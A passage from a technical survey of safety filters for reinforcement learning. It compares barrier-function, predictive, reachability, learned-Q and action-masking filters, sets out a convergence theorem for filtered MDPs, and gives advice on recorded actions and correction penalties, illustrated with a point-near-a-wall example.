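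All this assumes that the car goes where the model predicts. Robust versions, such as the one Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe, replace each predicted state with a set that contains every state that disturbances within a known bound could produce. Every state in these sets must satisfy the constraints. The last set must lie inside a terminal set, where the terminal controller can keep the car despite any disturbance within the bound. The sets usually grow along the horizon, which makes the filter more cautious.

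If the bound is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second planning problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the original problem is solvable. They also prove that this second problem yields a control barrier function, so the two families of filter are closely related.

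Planning at every step takes more computation than solving a barrier program. Krasowski and colleagues report that robust planning for fast machines is often limited to linear models. They also know of no straightforward way to keep the guarantee when obstacles move, because the terminal set may change with time. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) extends predictive filters to learned neural network models.

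### Reachability-based filters

A reachability-based filter does the hard computation in advance. Let m(s) be a safety margin, such as the distance to the wall, that is negative in failure states. The safety value function V(s) is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it does its best to avoid failure from now on. It satisfies

V(s) = min{ m(s), max over a of V(s′) }

where s′ is the state that follows from action a. (With disturbances, s′ is the worst state they could cause.) This resembles the Bellman equation for rewards, but it keeps the worst moment of the future instead of adding everything up. The states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the largest safe set. For the car, V is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, which is the barrier function from before.

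The same computation gives a fallback policy, which takes the action with the highest V(s′) in each state. The filter lets a proposal through if Q(s, a) = min{m(s), V(s′)} is at least zero, and executes the fallback otherwise. Suppose the learned policy proposes braking at 3 m/s² at 30 metres, where the car needs about 3.8. The filter then brakes at the full 8 m/s², which is much more than necessary but leaves a margin in case the road is wetter than expected. Krasowski and colleagues report that Fisac and colleagues (2019) favoured such fallbacks over projection, arguing that they perform better under real-world uncertainty.

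*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) extends this construction to requirements about the order and timing of events, such as reaching a charger before the battery is empty. The value then measures how well the machine can still satisfy the whole requirement, and the filter intervenes only when a proposed action would make satisfying it impossible.

V can be computed exactly only for small systems, because the standard method stores it on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, a four-dimensional state needs 100 million points and a six-dimensional state needs a trillion. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four dimensions. Neural networks can approximate V for much larger systems, including walking robots, but the approximation has no automatic guarantee.

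*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of monitor for checking a proposed action, value-based and rollout-based. A value-based monitor evaluates V or Q once, which is fast but relies entirely on that function. A rollout-based monitor simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepts the proposal if the simulated machine reaches a known safe set without failing on the way. A bad fallback policy then makes the filter intervene more often, as *Human-AI Safety* notes, but does not make it unsafe.

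One rollout covers only the disturbances in that simulation. A filter can instead propagate sets of states, which covers every disturbance within a bound. Krasowski and colleagues say that the computation this requires usually grows polynomially with the number of state dimensions, not exponentially, but the method works only with sets of certain shapes.

A single fallback can also be needlessly restrictive. A filter that can only brake will stop a car in front of an obstacle even if the next lane is free. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several fallback policies in parallel and keeps those whose paths stay safe. Each of these yields a constraint on the current action. The filter picks the constraint that allows the largest volume of actions and solves one quadratic program. In simulations that included a quadrotor and a car on a road with changing friction, the computation took milliseconds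 on average, and the filter failed less often than filters with one fallback. Its safety proof still assumes certified fallback policies.

### Filters learned without a model

If no model is available, the filter can learn from failures which actions are dangerous. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) trains a second reinforcement learning agent whose only task is to stay safe. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each safe step and a large penalty when it enters an unsafe state.

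A fixed penalty would not work well because discounting shrinks it. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 200 steps away is discounted to 13% of its size, and the rewards collected before the crash could outweigh it. Sue and colleagues instead let the penalty grow with time, to 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)) at step t. Discounted back to any earlier step, it is at least 1/(1 − γ), which is more than the total reward from any sequence of safe steps. The best achievable return is therefore positive where the machine can stay safe and negative where a crash is unavoidable, provided the crash comes before the training episode ends. The filter accepts a proposed action if Q(s, a) is above a threshold of zero and otherwise executes the action with the highest Q.

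They prove that this keeps the machine in the safe set if Q is exactly right, but note that the guarantee does not hold when Q is learned. The filter uses Q both to check the proposed action and to choose a replacement, so if Q overestimates the value of a dangerous action, the filter may let that action through or choose it as the safest option.

As a practical remedy, Sue and colleagues raise the threshold, which shrinks the set of states that the filter treats as safe. In a simulated driving task, all 100 episodes were safe with a threshold of 67.38, which they found by a parameter search. This result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The safety agent also learns by experiencing failures, so engineers need a simulator or a machine that can survive them. For their test on a soft robotic limb, Sue and colleagues trained the value function in simulation.

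Other methods train a separate recovery policy to take over when failure seems likely. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is especially useful when recognising danger is easier than learning the best policy for the task.

A compromise is to learn the dynamics first and then build a conventional filter on them. Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSULE*, train an ensemble of neural networks on recorded data before any online learning. Each network predicts the change in state as f(s) + g(s)a, plus a standard deviation σ(s). The filter averages these predictions and applies a discrete-time barrier condition to the pessimistic next state

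s + f(s) + g(s)a − pσ(s)

where p sets the confidence level. With TRPO as the base learner on Safety Gymnasium tasks, they report returns similar to those of existing methods and significantly fewer violations.

The margin as published has two weaknesses. Subtracting pσ from the state is cautious only if h increases with every coordinate. In the wall example, where h = 1 − x, the subtraction would move the predicted position away from the wall and loosen the constraint. The margin also uses the average noise the networks predict rather than the disagreement among them, which is the usual sign of missing data. The filter could therefore be overconfident in states that the recorded data do not cover.

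### Projection, replacement and masking

After a filter identifies which actions are safe, it must select one to execute. Projection selects the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. Replacement uses a fallback or a random safe action instead. Masking restricts the policy to safe actions.

The same policy behaves very differently under these methods. At x = 0.8, for example, the barrier rule allows velocities from −3 to 0.4 m/s. If the policy draws its proposals from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, about 88% of them are unsafe.

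| Method | Executed velocities | Average, m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 88% exactly 0.4, the rest unchanged | 0.37 |
| Replacement by stopping | 88% exactly 0, the rest unchanged | 0.02 |
| Random replacement | 88% spread evenly from −3 to 0.4, the rest unchanged | −1.13 |
| Masking by truncation | the safe part of the Gaussian, scaled up 8.7 times | 0.16 |
| Masking by rescaling | the whole Gaussian, shifted and squeezed to 57% of its width | −0.73 |

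Projection changes the policy's proposed action the least, but it gives the learner far more experience with actions on the boundary of the safe set than with actions inside it. Krasowski and colleagues found that a few projections in a row can quickly leave very few safe actions, and that small numerical errors at the boundary can make an action unsafe. Random replacement instead explores the safe actions evenly, but makes it harder for the policy to exploit what it has learned.

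The rescaling mask maps the full range of −3 to 3 onto −3 to 0.4. It also changes safe proposals, turning a proposed 0 into −1.3. It is therefore not least restrictive in the sense defined earlier, although every safe velocity remains available. The policy has to learn that the same output produces different velocities in different states.

Projection and replacement can sit between the learner and the environment without changes to the learner's code, whereas masking often changes the policy itself. This is easy with a handful of discrete actions. The mask sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) does this by adding a very large negative number to the network's output for each forbidden action, and notes that the policy gradient remains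 valid.

DQN needs the mask both when it chooses an action and when it finds the highest Q-value in the next state. Without the mask in the second step, it would estimate a state's value using actions that the mask blocks there. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) applies the mask in both steps of Q-learning for a hypersonic aircraft. Its mask also requires the next state to belong to a set from which the aircraft can continue safely, to avoid the weakness of one-step filters.

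### Masks for continuous actions

Krasowski and colleagues proposed a rescaling mask for continuous actions, but it requires the safe actions to form a box with the same centre as the full action space. Safe sets often have other shapes. For example, a simplified quadrotor with two rotors rises according to the sum of their thrusts and turns according to the difference, so whether one thrust is safe depends on the other. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) tried to fit a box into the safe set of such a quadrotor, but their program often found no solution. They developed three masks for general convex sets.

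The ray mask draws a line from the centre c of the safe set through the proposed action a, and shrinks the distance along it:

a_safe = c + (λ_safe / λ_all)(a − c)

Here λ_safe is the distance from c to the edge of the safe set in that direction, and λ_all is the distance from c to the edge of the full action space. The mapping is one-to-one, so different proposals always lead to different actions. Stolz and colleagues prove that PPO's gradient is the same whether the ray mask is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment, so engineers can add the mask without changing PPO.

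The generator mask applies to zonotopes, which are sets of the form c + Gβ, where each component of β lies between −1 and 1. The policy outputs β, which the mask converts into a safe action by matrix multiplication. G must have the same number of columns in every state because the network's output layer cannot change size. If G has more columns than there are action dimensions, several outputs can produce the same action.

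The distributional mask truncates the policy's probability distribution, as in the table above. There is no simple formula for sampling from a truncated Gaussian in several dimensions, so the mask samples with a random walk inside the safe set. On a walking robot with six action dimensions, this made computation about 170 times slower than plain PPO, while the generator mask made it 1.6 times slower and the ray mask 2.7 times slower. All three masks assume that the safe set is convex and has already been computed by another method. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but not go straight on, its safe actions form two separate pieces, so the masks do not apply.

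*Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025) made truncation faster and extended it to such separate pieces. Its sampler draws ordinary Gaussian samples until one is safe, and switches to the random walk after 100 failures. Under truncation, the log-probability of an executed action is log π(a) − log Z, where Z is the probability that an ordinary sample is safe. The paper also corrected the 2024 version of the mask, which treated Z as a constant even though it depends on the policy.

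In the wall example, Z is about 0.12. If the point executes a velocity of 0.3 and this turns out well, the update should make 0.3 more likely. The truncated distribution has an average of only 0.16, so this requires raising the mean of the original Gaussian. Without the correction, the update lowers that mean instead, because 0.3 is below its current value of 1.

The correction made a large difference on two navigation tasks, where both PPO and SAC struggled or failed without it. On a quadrotor, PPO did slightly better without the correction when the safe sets were polytopes, for which Z is only approximate, but failed without it when they were boxes, for which Z is exact.

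*CAMEL* (2025) uses limits suggested by a language model to mask the actions of TD3, a deterministic learner. It lifts the mask at random during training so that the policy does not depend too much on bad suggestions. Such a mask may speed up learning, but it is not a safety filter.

The table compares the main types. The last column assumes that the learner records its own proposals and treats the filter as part of the environment.

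| Filter | Model needed | Guarantee | Cost per step | Change in the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | dynamics, usually control-affine, and a valid h | permanent, if the model and h are right and updates are frequent enough | a small quadratic program or a formula | none |
| Predictive | dynamics, a bound on disturbances and a terminal safe set | permanent, while errors stay within the bound | an optimisation over the whole horizon | none |
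| Reachability, exact value function | dynamics and a bound on disturbances, up to about four state dimensions | permanent, with the largest safe set | a table lookup | none |
| Rollout of a fallback policy | a simulator and a known safe set | permanent, if the simulation covers the machine's real behaviour | one simulation per fallback | none |
| One-step safety layer | a one-step prediction learned from data | none beyond the next step | a few arithmetic operations | none |
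| Learned Q-function | none | only if Q is exact | one or two network evaluations | none, but a second agent must learn Q |
| Discrete mask | a safety check for each action | the same as that of the check | one check per action | masked probabilities or Q-values |
| Continuous mask | the set of safe actions in every state | the same as that of the set | computing the set, plus anything from a matrix product to a random walk | none for PPO with the ray mask, new log-probabilities for truncation |

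## What can be proved for any learner

A learner that records the actions it proposes needs no information about the filter, because the filter and the machine act as a single environment in which several actions may have the same effect. This environment is an MDP, so theorems about learning in MDPs apply to it. The argument covers learners as different as PPO and DQN, but many practical filters don't meet its conditions, and most practical learners have no general convergence theorem.

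### The filtered MDP

Oh and colleagues call the combined environment the filtered MDP. If P is the machine's transition rule, r the reward and φ the filter, then

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

Here a is the proposal, but the next state and the reward are those of the executed action φ(s, a). The discount factor and the set of possible proposals stay the same. In the wall example, with the point at x = 0.8 and the barrier filter at η = 0.2, proposals of 0.4, 1 and 3 m/s all move the point to 0.84 and earn the same reward.

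In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) studied shields, which are filters that a computer derives from logical rules and a finite model of the machine. They pointed out that a shield and a Markov decision process (MDP) together make another standard MDP, so any algorithm that converges on standard MDPs also converges with a shield. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) used a filter that replaces an unsafe action with a random safe one. They proved that the best policy in the filtered environment gets as much reward as the best policy the filter permits.

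Neither result compares the filtered learner with the best safe policy, because a filter may forbid safe actions. Oh and colleagues close this gap by assuming a least-restrictive filter.

### The theorem and its proof

Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The largest safe set is closed and not empty, and the spaces and functions involved are regular enough for expectations to make sense (in technical terms, Borel spaces and measurable functions).
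- Every training episode starts in the largest safe set.
- The transition rule and the reward do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A least-restrictive filter exists, and it is a fixed function of the state and the proposal.

The theorem has three parts:

1. **Safety.** Whatever the learner proposes during training, the system never leaves the largest safe set.
2. **Convergence.** A learner that converges on stationary, discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP.
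3. **Optimality.** Suppose the return of the base policy in the filtered MDP is within ε of the best possible from every state. Then the base policy and the filter together are safe, and their return is within ε of the best that any safe policy can achieve.

Safety follows by the same induction as before. Convergence follows from the learner's existing convergence proof, because the filtered MDP is of the kind that proof requires. The filter is fixed, so P_φ and r_φ do not change over time, and r_φ is bounded because r is. The learner observes only states, its own proposals and rewards, so each step of the proof still holds with P_φ and r_φ in place of P and r.

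The optimality proof compares two Bellman equations. In the filtered MDP, the best achievable value satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

where s′ follows from the executed action φ(s, a). For policies that choose only safe actions, it satisfies

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

The filter outputs only safe actions and passes every safe action unchanged, so the maximum in the filtered MDP equals the maximum over safe actions, and the two equations are the same. They have only one bounded solution, because applying the right-hand side to two different value functions reduces the largest gap between them to at most γ times its original size. The best achievable values are therefore equal.

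Running the learned base policy in the filtered MDP produces the same executed actions, states and rewards as running it with the filter on the real machine. Its return is therefore the same in both, so if its shortfall is at most ε in the filtered MDP, it is also at most ε on the real machine with the filter.

Oh and colleagues show that every policy has some chance of failure outside the largest safe set. A policy that is certain never to fail must therefore take only actions that the filter classifies as safe.

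The proof of optimality requires only that, for each safe action, some proposal leads the filter to output it. This is weaker than the full definition of a least-restrictive filter, which must leave safe proposals unchanged. The proof therefore covers the rescaling mask from the previous section, even though the mask changes safe proposals. It also covers random replacement, because the value of an unsafe proposal is then an average over the values of safe actions, which cannot exceed the value of the best one. In theory, projection, a fallback and random replacement all leave the best achievable return unchanged, but the time a learner takes to reach it may differ greatly between them.

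### What a cautious filter costs

A barrier filter with η below 1 is not least restrictive. In the wall example, at x = 0.8, a least-restrictive filter allows a velocity of 2 m/s, which takes the point exactly to the wall in one step. The barrier filter with η = 0.2 lets the gap shrink by at most a fifth per step, so after ten steps the point is at least 0.021 metres from the wall.

Whether this matters depends on the task. The table gives the smallest number of steps that each filter allows.

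| Task | Least-restrictive filter | Barrier filter, η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| from 0.8 to the wall itself | 1 | never |
| from 0.8 to within 1 cm of the wall | 1 | 14 |
| from 0.8 to 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| from 0.2 to 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the reward is 1 for every step that ends within a centimetre of the wall. With γ = 0.99, the best return starting from 0.8 is 100 under the least-restrictive filter and about 88 under the barrier filter. With γ = 0.9, the 13-step delay has a much larger effect, reducing the best return from 10 to about 2.5. If only touching the wall is rewarded, the return under the barrier filter is zero, however long the learner trains.

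The filter does not reduce the best achievable performance if some optimal safe policy uses only actions that the filter accepts, as when the point moves from 0.8 to 0.5. A goal well away from the wall does not ensure this, because the barrier filter limits velocity anywhere within 1.5 metres of the wall. The least-restrictive filter does so only within 0.3 metres. Under the barrier filter, a point moving from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore takes two more steps, although it stays at least half a metre from the wall.

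Convergence still holds if φ is fixed and accepts only some of the safe actions, because the same proof works with "accepted" in place of "safe". The learner can then approach the best return that the filter permits. Hunt and colleagues proved this version. If, in every state, taking the best accepted action once and acting optimally afterwards reduces the return by at most δ, then the total loss is at most δ/(1 − γ). In the task of staying within a centimetre of the wall, one accepted action causes at most one step of delay, so with γ = 0.99, δ is 1 and the bound is 100. The actual loss is 12, so the bound is too loose to be of much use here.

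Oh and colleagues recommend using the most permissive filter available. The good returns in their experiments illustrate the theorem, but the theorem does not cover those experiments because they used neural approximations.

### Filters that change or remember

The theorem also requires the same proposal in the same state to have the same distribution of effects throughout training. RL-CBF violates this requirement by design, because its margin shrinks as data accumulate. It may reduce a proposed velocity early in training but leave the same velocity unchanged later, so the learner's environment changes during training. Training is still safe if every version of the filter is safe, but the convergence argument applies only once the filter stops changing.

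A filter with memory causes a different problem, which Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate with a hot water tank. The tank holds 100 litres, and its inlet valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in per second, and there may be no outflow. The filter therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, and closing it less than three seconds after it opened. A learner that sees only the water level cannot tell whether a command to close the valve will work. The process it observes is no longer Markov, so the theorem does not apply.

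Adding the filter's memory to the learner's state fixes this problem. Here, that memory is the valve's position and the time since it last moved. A predictive filter that reuses its previous plan when the solver fails has the same problem, because the executed action then depends on the old plan.

Random disturbances can leave the largest safe set empty. If a simulator adds Gaussian noise to the position of the point, a jump of any size has a nonzero probability, including one through the wall from a kilometre away. No position is then certain to be safe, so the theorem guarantees nothing. To avoid this, the disturbances must have a limited range. Robust filters also require this.

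A reset procedure can violate the requirement on starting states. For example, if an episode starts with the car 24 metres from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, the car will crash whichever filter is used.

### Which learners converge at all

The convergence result carries over a learning algorithm's existing convergence theorem, so its usefulness depends on that theorem. Oh and colleagues mention such theorems for Q-learning with a table of values, a class of actor-critic methods, and soft policy iteration, the idealised procedure that SAC approximates. These theorems have their own conditions, which Oh and colleagues note must also hold in the filtered MDP. Tabular Q-learning, for example, needs step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate and a learner that keeps trying every action in every state.

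In practice, PPO, TD3, SAC and DQN use neural networks and usually step sizes that do not shrink as convergence proofs require. No general theorem shows that they converge to an optimal policy even without a filter, so there is no such guarantee to extend to learning with one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) prove that, for projection filters, the best achievable value is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or the policy. They add that this result offers limited practical guidance because learners rarely find optimal policies in continuous spaces.

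Many proofs for policy gradient methods show only convergence to a stationary point, where small changes to the policy's parameters do not affect the return to first order. These guarantees also hold with a filter, but the filter can create bad stationary points. Suppose the goal is at 0.5 and the reward at each step is minus the distance to it. The point starts at 0.8, and a deterministic policy proposes 2.5 m/s everywhere. A least-restrictive filter cuts the first proposal to 2 m/s, which takes the point to the wall, and then holds it there. Small changes to the proposed speed do not change this motion, so they do not change the return.

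Proposing 2.4 or 2.6 instead would change nothing, so the gradient is zero. The policy is at a stationary point with a return of −50 (for γ = 0.99), although a velocity of −3 would reach the goal in one step and earn a return of 0. Without the filter, a slightly smaller velocity would earn a slightly better reward, so the gradient would point in the right direction. The example does not contradict the theorem, whose optimality claim applies only to a policy that is already nearly optimal in the filtered MDP. Exploration noise can help the learner escape if it is large enough to occasionally produce safe proposals.

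### Does projection destroy convergence?

Suttle, Sharma and colleagues (2024) write in *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that filters based on projection guarantee safety but lose any convergence guarantee the underlying learner had. They instead sample directly from the safe actions.

Suttle and colleagues use the truncated policy described earlier, π_C, which restricts the ordinary policy π to C(x), the set of actions that keep the next state in the safe set. Hunt and colleagues had warned that sampling this way may interfere with training, because the actions no longer come from the distribution the agent learned. Suttle and colleagues avoid this problem by differentiating the truncated distribution itself, including the correction for Z(x), the probability that an action sampled from π is safe.

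Their algorithm, Safe-RPG, computes each update in three steps:

1. It runs the truncated policy for a random number of steps, continuing with probability γ each time. The state in which it stops is a fair sample of the states the policy visits, weighted by the discount.
2. It draws an action there and runs on for a second random time, now continuing with probability √γ. It adds up the rewards, multiplying the one at step t by γ^(t/2). The run reaches step t with probability γ^(t/2), so on average that reward counts with weight γᵗ, and the sum is an unbiased estimate of Q.
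3. It multiplies this estimate by ∇ log π_C and changes the policy's parameters in that direction. To estimate Z and its gradient, it averages over actions drawn evenly from C(x).

Suttle and colleagues prove that, for a specific algorithm with continuous states and actions, the parameters converge to stationary points of the expected return if the step sizes are suitable. The policy at such a point may not be optimal. The theorem of Oh and colleagues does not establish this convergence by itself. The estimate of ∇ log Z is a ratio of two averages, so it is slightly biased for any finite number of draws, and Suttle and colleagues' proof does not address this bias.

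The conditions exclude some ordinary machines. Suttle and colleagues assume that the volume of C(x) never falls below some positive number. On the edge of the car's largest safe set, the only safe action is full braking, so C(x) is a single point with no volume. Designers could plan for braking at only 6 m/s², which would let the car choose any braking rate between 6 and 8 m/s² at the edge of the new safe set. But that set is smaller, which may reduce return, and it doesn't meet the requirement of Oh and colleagues, whose optimality claim needs the largest safe set.

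Another assumption is that the states reachable in one step fill a positive volume. The car has two state variables, distance and speed, but only one action variable, so the possible next states from any state form a curve, which has no area. With smooth deterministic dynamics, the condition fails whenever the action has fewer dimensions than the state. Suttle and colleagues say their results also hold for random dynamics under standard ergodicity assumptions, which might cover more machines.

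They offer an experiment but no proof for their claim that projection loses convergence. They trained PPO to fly a simulated quadcopter to a goal. With a Gaussian policy and a safety filter, the quadcopter reached the goal when there was no obstacle or the obstacle was far away, but not when the obstacle was directly between the start and the goal. The quadcopter stayed safe in every case. With their own method, which uses a Beta distribution rescaled to fit a box inside the safe set, it got past an obstacle and reached the goal.

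This comparison changes both the distribution and the method of enforcing safety, so it cannot show that projection alone caused the failure. The failure also resembles the deadlock described earlier, in which a robot stops in front of a pillar. PPO may have failed to find a better policy that was possible with the filter. That would be a serious practical weakness, but it would not show that projection had invalidated a convergence theorem.

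*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) identifies the cases in which the objection is right. One is Q-learning when the learner estimates Q only for executed actions. Suppose the goal is again at 0.5, the point is at 0.8, and the filter never executes a velocity above 2. The learner may estimate Q correctly for every safe action, but its estimates for velocities above 2 are guesses. If the highest estimate happens to be at 2.5, projection changes the action to 2 and sends the point to the wall, although −3 is the best action. Gros and colleagues recommend choosing the safe action with the highest Q-value instead of projecting the action with the highest Q-value overall.

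In the filtered MDP, the same learner would record the proposal of 2.5 with its actual result, learn that 2.5 is as bad as 2, and rank −3 above both.

Gros and colleagues find that whether a policy gradient is biased also depends on how the learner uses the proposed and executed actions. A deterministic method that evaluates executed actions generally gets a biased gradient unless it differentiates through the projection. With a stochastic policy, the gradient is unbiased if the learner takes ∇ log π at the proposed action and uses the advantage of the executed one.

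The two positions therefore conflict only if one reads Suttle and colleagues' claim as covering every way of using projection. The claim is right for a learner that ignores the projection and treats executed actions as its own choices, but wrong for one that records its proposals in a filtered MDP with a fixed filter. For example, the algorithm from which they derived Safe-RPG converges to stationary points on ordinary MDPs if the rewards are bounded and the policy is smooth enough. A projection filter in the environment affects neither condition, so the algorithm keeps its guarantee under projection as long as the filtered MDP also meets the conditions on which states the policy visits. The stationary point may still be a poor one, as it may be without projection.

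## Changes to the training loop: recorded actions, penalties and resets

Even with a valid filter, an engineer has to decide which action the learner records, whether to reduce the reward when the filter corrects an action, and where each episode starts. PPO may learn nothing if one of these choices is wrong.

### One training step under a filter

Suppose the point is again at x = 0.8, with the wall at 1 and the barrier filter at η = 0.2, which allows at most 0.4 m/s. The goal is at 0.5, and the reward is minus the distance to it after the step. One training step then goes as follows:

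1. The policy proposes 1.2 m/s.
2. The filter executes the closest safe action, 0.4 m/s.
3. The point moves to 0.84 and earns a reward of −0.34.
4. The learner stores the state, the action, the next state and the reward, and later uses this record to update the policy.

There are two actions to choose from in the last step. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four kinds of record, which they call learning tuples. In the table, the penalty is the square of the correction, 0.8² = 0.64.

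| Learning tuple | State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.80 | 1.2 (proposed) | 0.84 | −0.34 |
| Adaption penalty | 0.80 | 1.2 (proposed) | 0.84 | −0.98 |
| Safe action | 0.80 | 0.4 (executed) | 0.84 | −0.34 |
| Both | the adaption penalty record and the safe action record | | | |

The next state in the tuple is always the one the system actually reached. If the proposed action is already safe, the executed action is the same and there is no penalty, so the choice of tuple makes no difference.

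*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) describes another option for filters that simulate the proposed action. The learner stores the executed action with its real result and the unsafe proposed action with its simulated result, so it could learn the consequences of a crash without crashing. The paper proposes this only for off-policy learners and leaves testing it to future work.

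### Which action to record

An on-policy learner should record the action it proposes rather than the one executed after filtering, because its policy gradient is correct only for actions drawn from the current policy. Executed actions follow a different distribution. For example, if the policy is a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the filter caps velocity at 0.4, then 88% of the executed velocities are exactly 0.4.

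Recording executed actions makes the update very sensitive to errors in the critic. If the critic overestimates the value of the state by δ, every advantage is too low by δ. For the mean of this Gaussian, ∇ log π is (a − 1)/0.25, which averages zero over the proposals, so the error cancels out. Over the executed actions it averages about −2.5, so the same error pushes the mean up by 2.5δ, towards the wall. Counting only the immediate reward, the correct part of that update is −0.0045, and an overestimate of 0.002 reverses the update's direction.

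PPO has a further problem when the filter replaces actions instead of projecting them. For each recorded action, PPO computes the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and the objective gives no benefit for pushing this ratio beyond a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose a Gaussian policy has a standard deviation of 0.5 and its mean falls from 1 to 0.95. The ratio rises to 1.10 for a typical proposal of 0.5, but to 1.81 for a replacement action of −2, which the policy would almost never choose. Krasowski and colleagues also suspect that recording executed actions works worse with replacement than with projection because replacement actions are less likely under the policy.

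Experiments support this advice for PPO. The *Ablation Study* trained 880 agents with PPO and SAC on a pendulum and two spacecraft docking tasks, with ten seeds per configuration. Recording the executed action stopped PPO from improving in almost all of the study's experiments. Krasowski and colleagues found that it also clearly harmed PPO on their quadrotor.

Off-policy learners can record either the proposed or the executed action, because the Bellman equation holds whichever policy chose the action. Q(s, a) is the value of proposing a if the learner records proposals, and the value of executing a if it records executed actions. In the second case, the critic is never trained on unsafe actions, so the algorithm must filter every action before evaluating it with the critic, both when it computes the Bellman target and when it updates the policy. Otherwise it relies on estimates for unsafe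 actions that have no training data behind them, as in the Q-learning example of Gros and colleagues.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the critic on executed actions, because otherwise the value function "assigns outcomes to actions that were never actually applied." This objection holds if Q is supposed to describe the machine alone, but not in the filtered MDP, where proposing 1.2 m/s takes the point to 0.84.

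Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, compared training the critic on proposed actions with training it on executed actions, using SAC on a simulated cart that balances a pole. Their filter used a linear model fitted to data. With a correction penalty in both cases, none of ten runs stalled when the critic learned from proposed actions, and one of ten stalled when it learned from executed actions. That difference could easily be chance. The difference in speed is clearer, because filtering every target action made training about six times slower.

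Recording executed actions makes more sense when the learner treats the filter as an expert to imitate, an option that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues mention for off-policy learners. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains policies this way to reproduce executed actions, with more weight on those that did better than expected. It also multiplies this weight by 1 + 5k, where k is the size of the correction divided by the largest possible action, capped at 1. In the example, where the correction is 0.8 m/s and the top speed is 3 m/s, this factor is about 2.3.

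A learner that also fits a model of the machine needs to record both the proposed action and the executed one. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores proposed actions in the buffers that train the policy and executed actions in the buffer that trains the model. If the filter reduced a proposed 1.2 m/s to 0.4 m/s, a model trained on proposals would wrongly predict that 1.2 m/s moves the point only 4 centimetres in a tenth of a second.

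As the policy improves, failures become rare, and a learned filter trained mostly on safe steps may get worse at predicting failures. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) therefore keeps safe and unsafe steps in separate buffers and fills every training batch from both in a fixed ratio.

### Penalising corrections

With the naive tuple, a proposal of 0.4 m/s and one of 3 m/s earn the same reward at x = 0.8. A correction penalty makes the second one worse. The simplest version takes off a constant c whenever the filter intervenes:

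r′ = r(s, φ(s, a)) − c if φ(s, a) ≠ a, and r′ = r(s, a) otherwise

The other common version grows with the correction:

r′ = r(s, φ(s, a)) − w ‖a − φ(s, a)‖²

The constant penalty is the same for a correction of 0.01 m/s as for one of 2.6 m/s. With w = 1, the squared penalty is 0.0001 for the small correction and 6.76 for the large one, so it gives the learner information about how far a proposed action is from safety. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with the squared penalty. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* uses the distance without squaring it, and *CBF-RL* (2025) uses a barrier-based term that never falls below −1.

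The appropriate weight w depends on the units of the action. If the program measured velocity in centimetres per second, the square of a 0.8 m/s correction would be 6,400 instead of 0.64. Kushwaha and Biron avoid this by dividing each component of the correction by half the range of that action. In the example, half the range is 3 m/s, so the squared correction becomes 0.07 in any units.

Designers have long used a different penalty, which subtracts β from the reward when the machine violates a constraint. A valid filter prevents all violations during training, so this penalty would never apply. A correction penalty also comes earlier than a violation penalty would without a filter. Suppose a car is 30 metres from a wall at 20 m/s and its policy proposes not to brake. The correction penalty lowers the reward for that step. Without a filter, the car would hit the wall about 1.9 seconds later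 even if it braked fully from its next decision on, and the violation penalty would apply only then.

A correction penalty covers only the constraints built into the filter. In one of Kushwaha and Biron's quadrotor tasks, the filter enforced only the minimum altitude, but the task also limited speed, angles and rotation. Policies trained with the filter and a correction penalty never broke the altitude limit in the standard tests, but they broke some limit on 12.6% of steps, about as often as plain SAC. SAC with a violation penalty for every limit broke none, but its return was lower, at 192 compared with 213.

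The *Ablation Study* also compared the two penalties, evaluating the trained policies without a filter. Training with a violation penalty and no filter was consistently among the best configurations. Filtered training with a constant correction penalty often did better with PPO, but not always with SAC. The docking rewards had been chosen with PPO in mind, which may have put SAC at a disadvantage.

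### Starting where the filter has a solution

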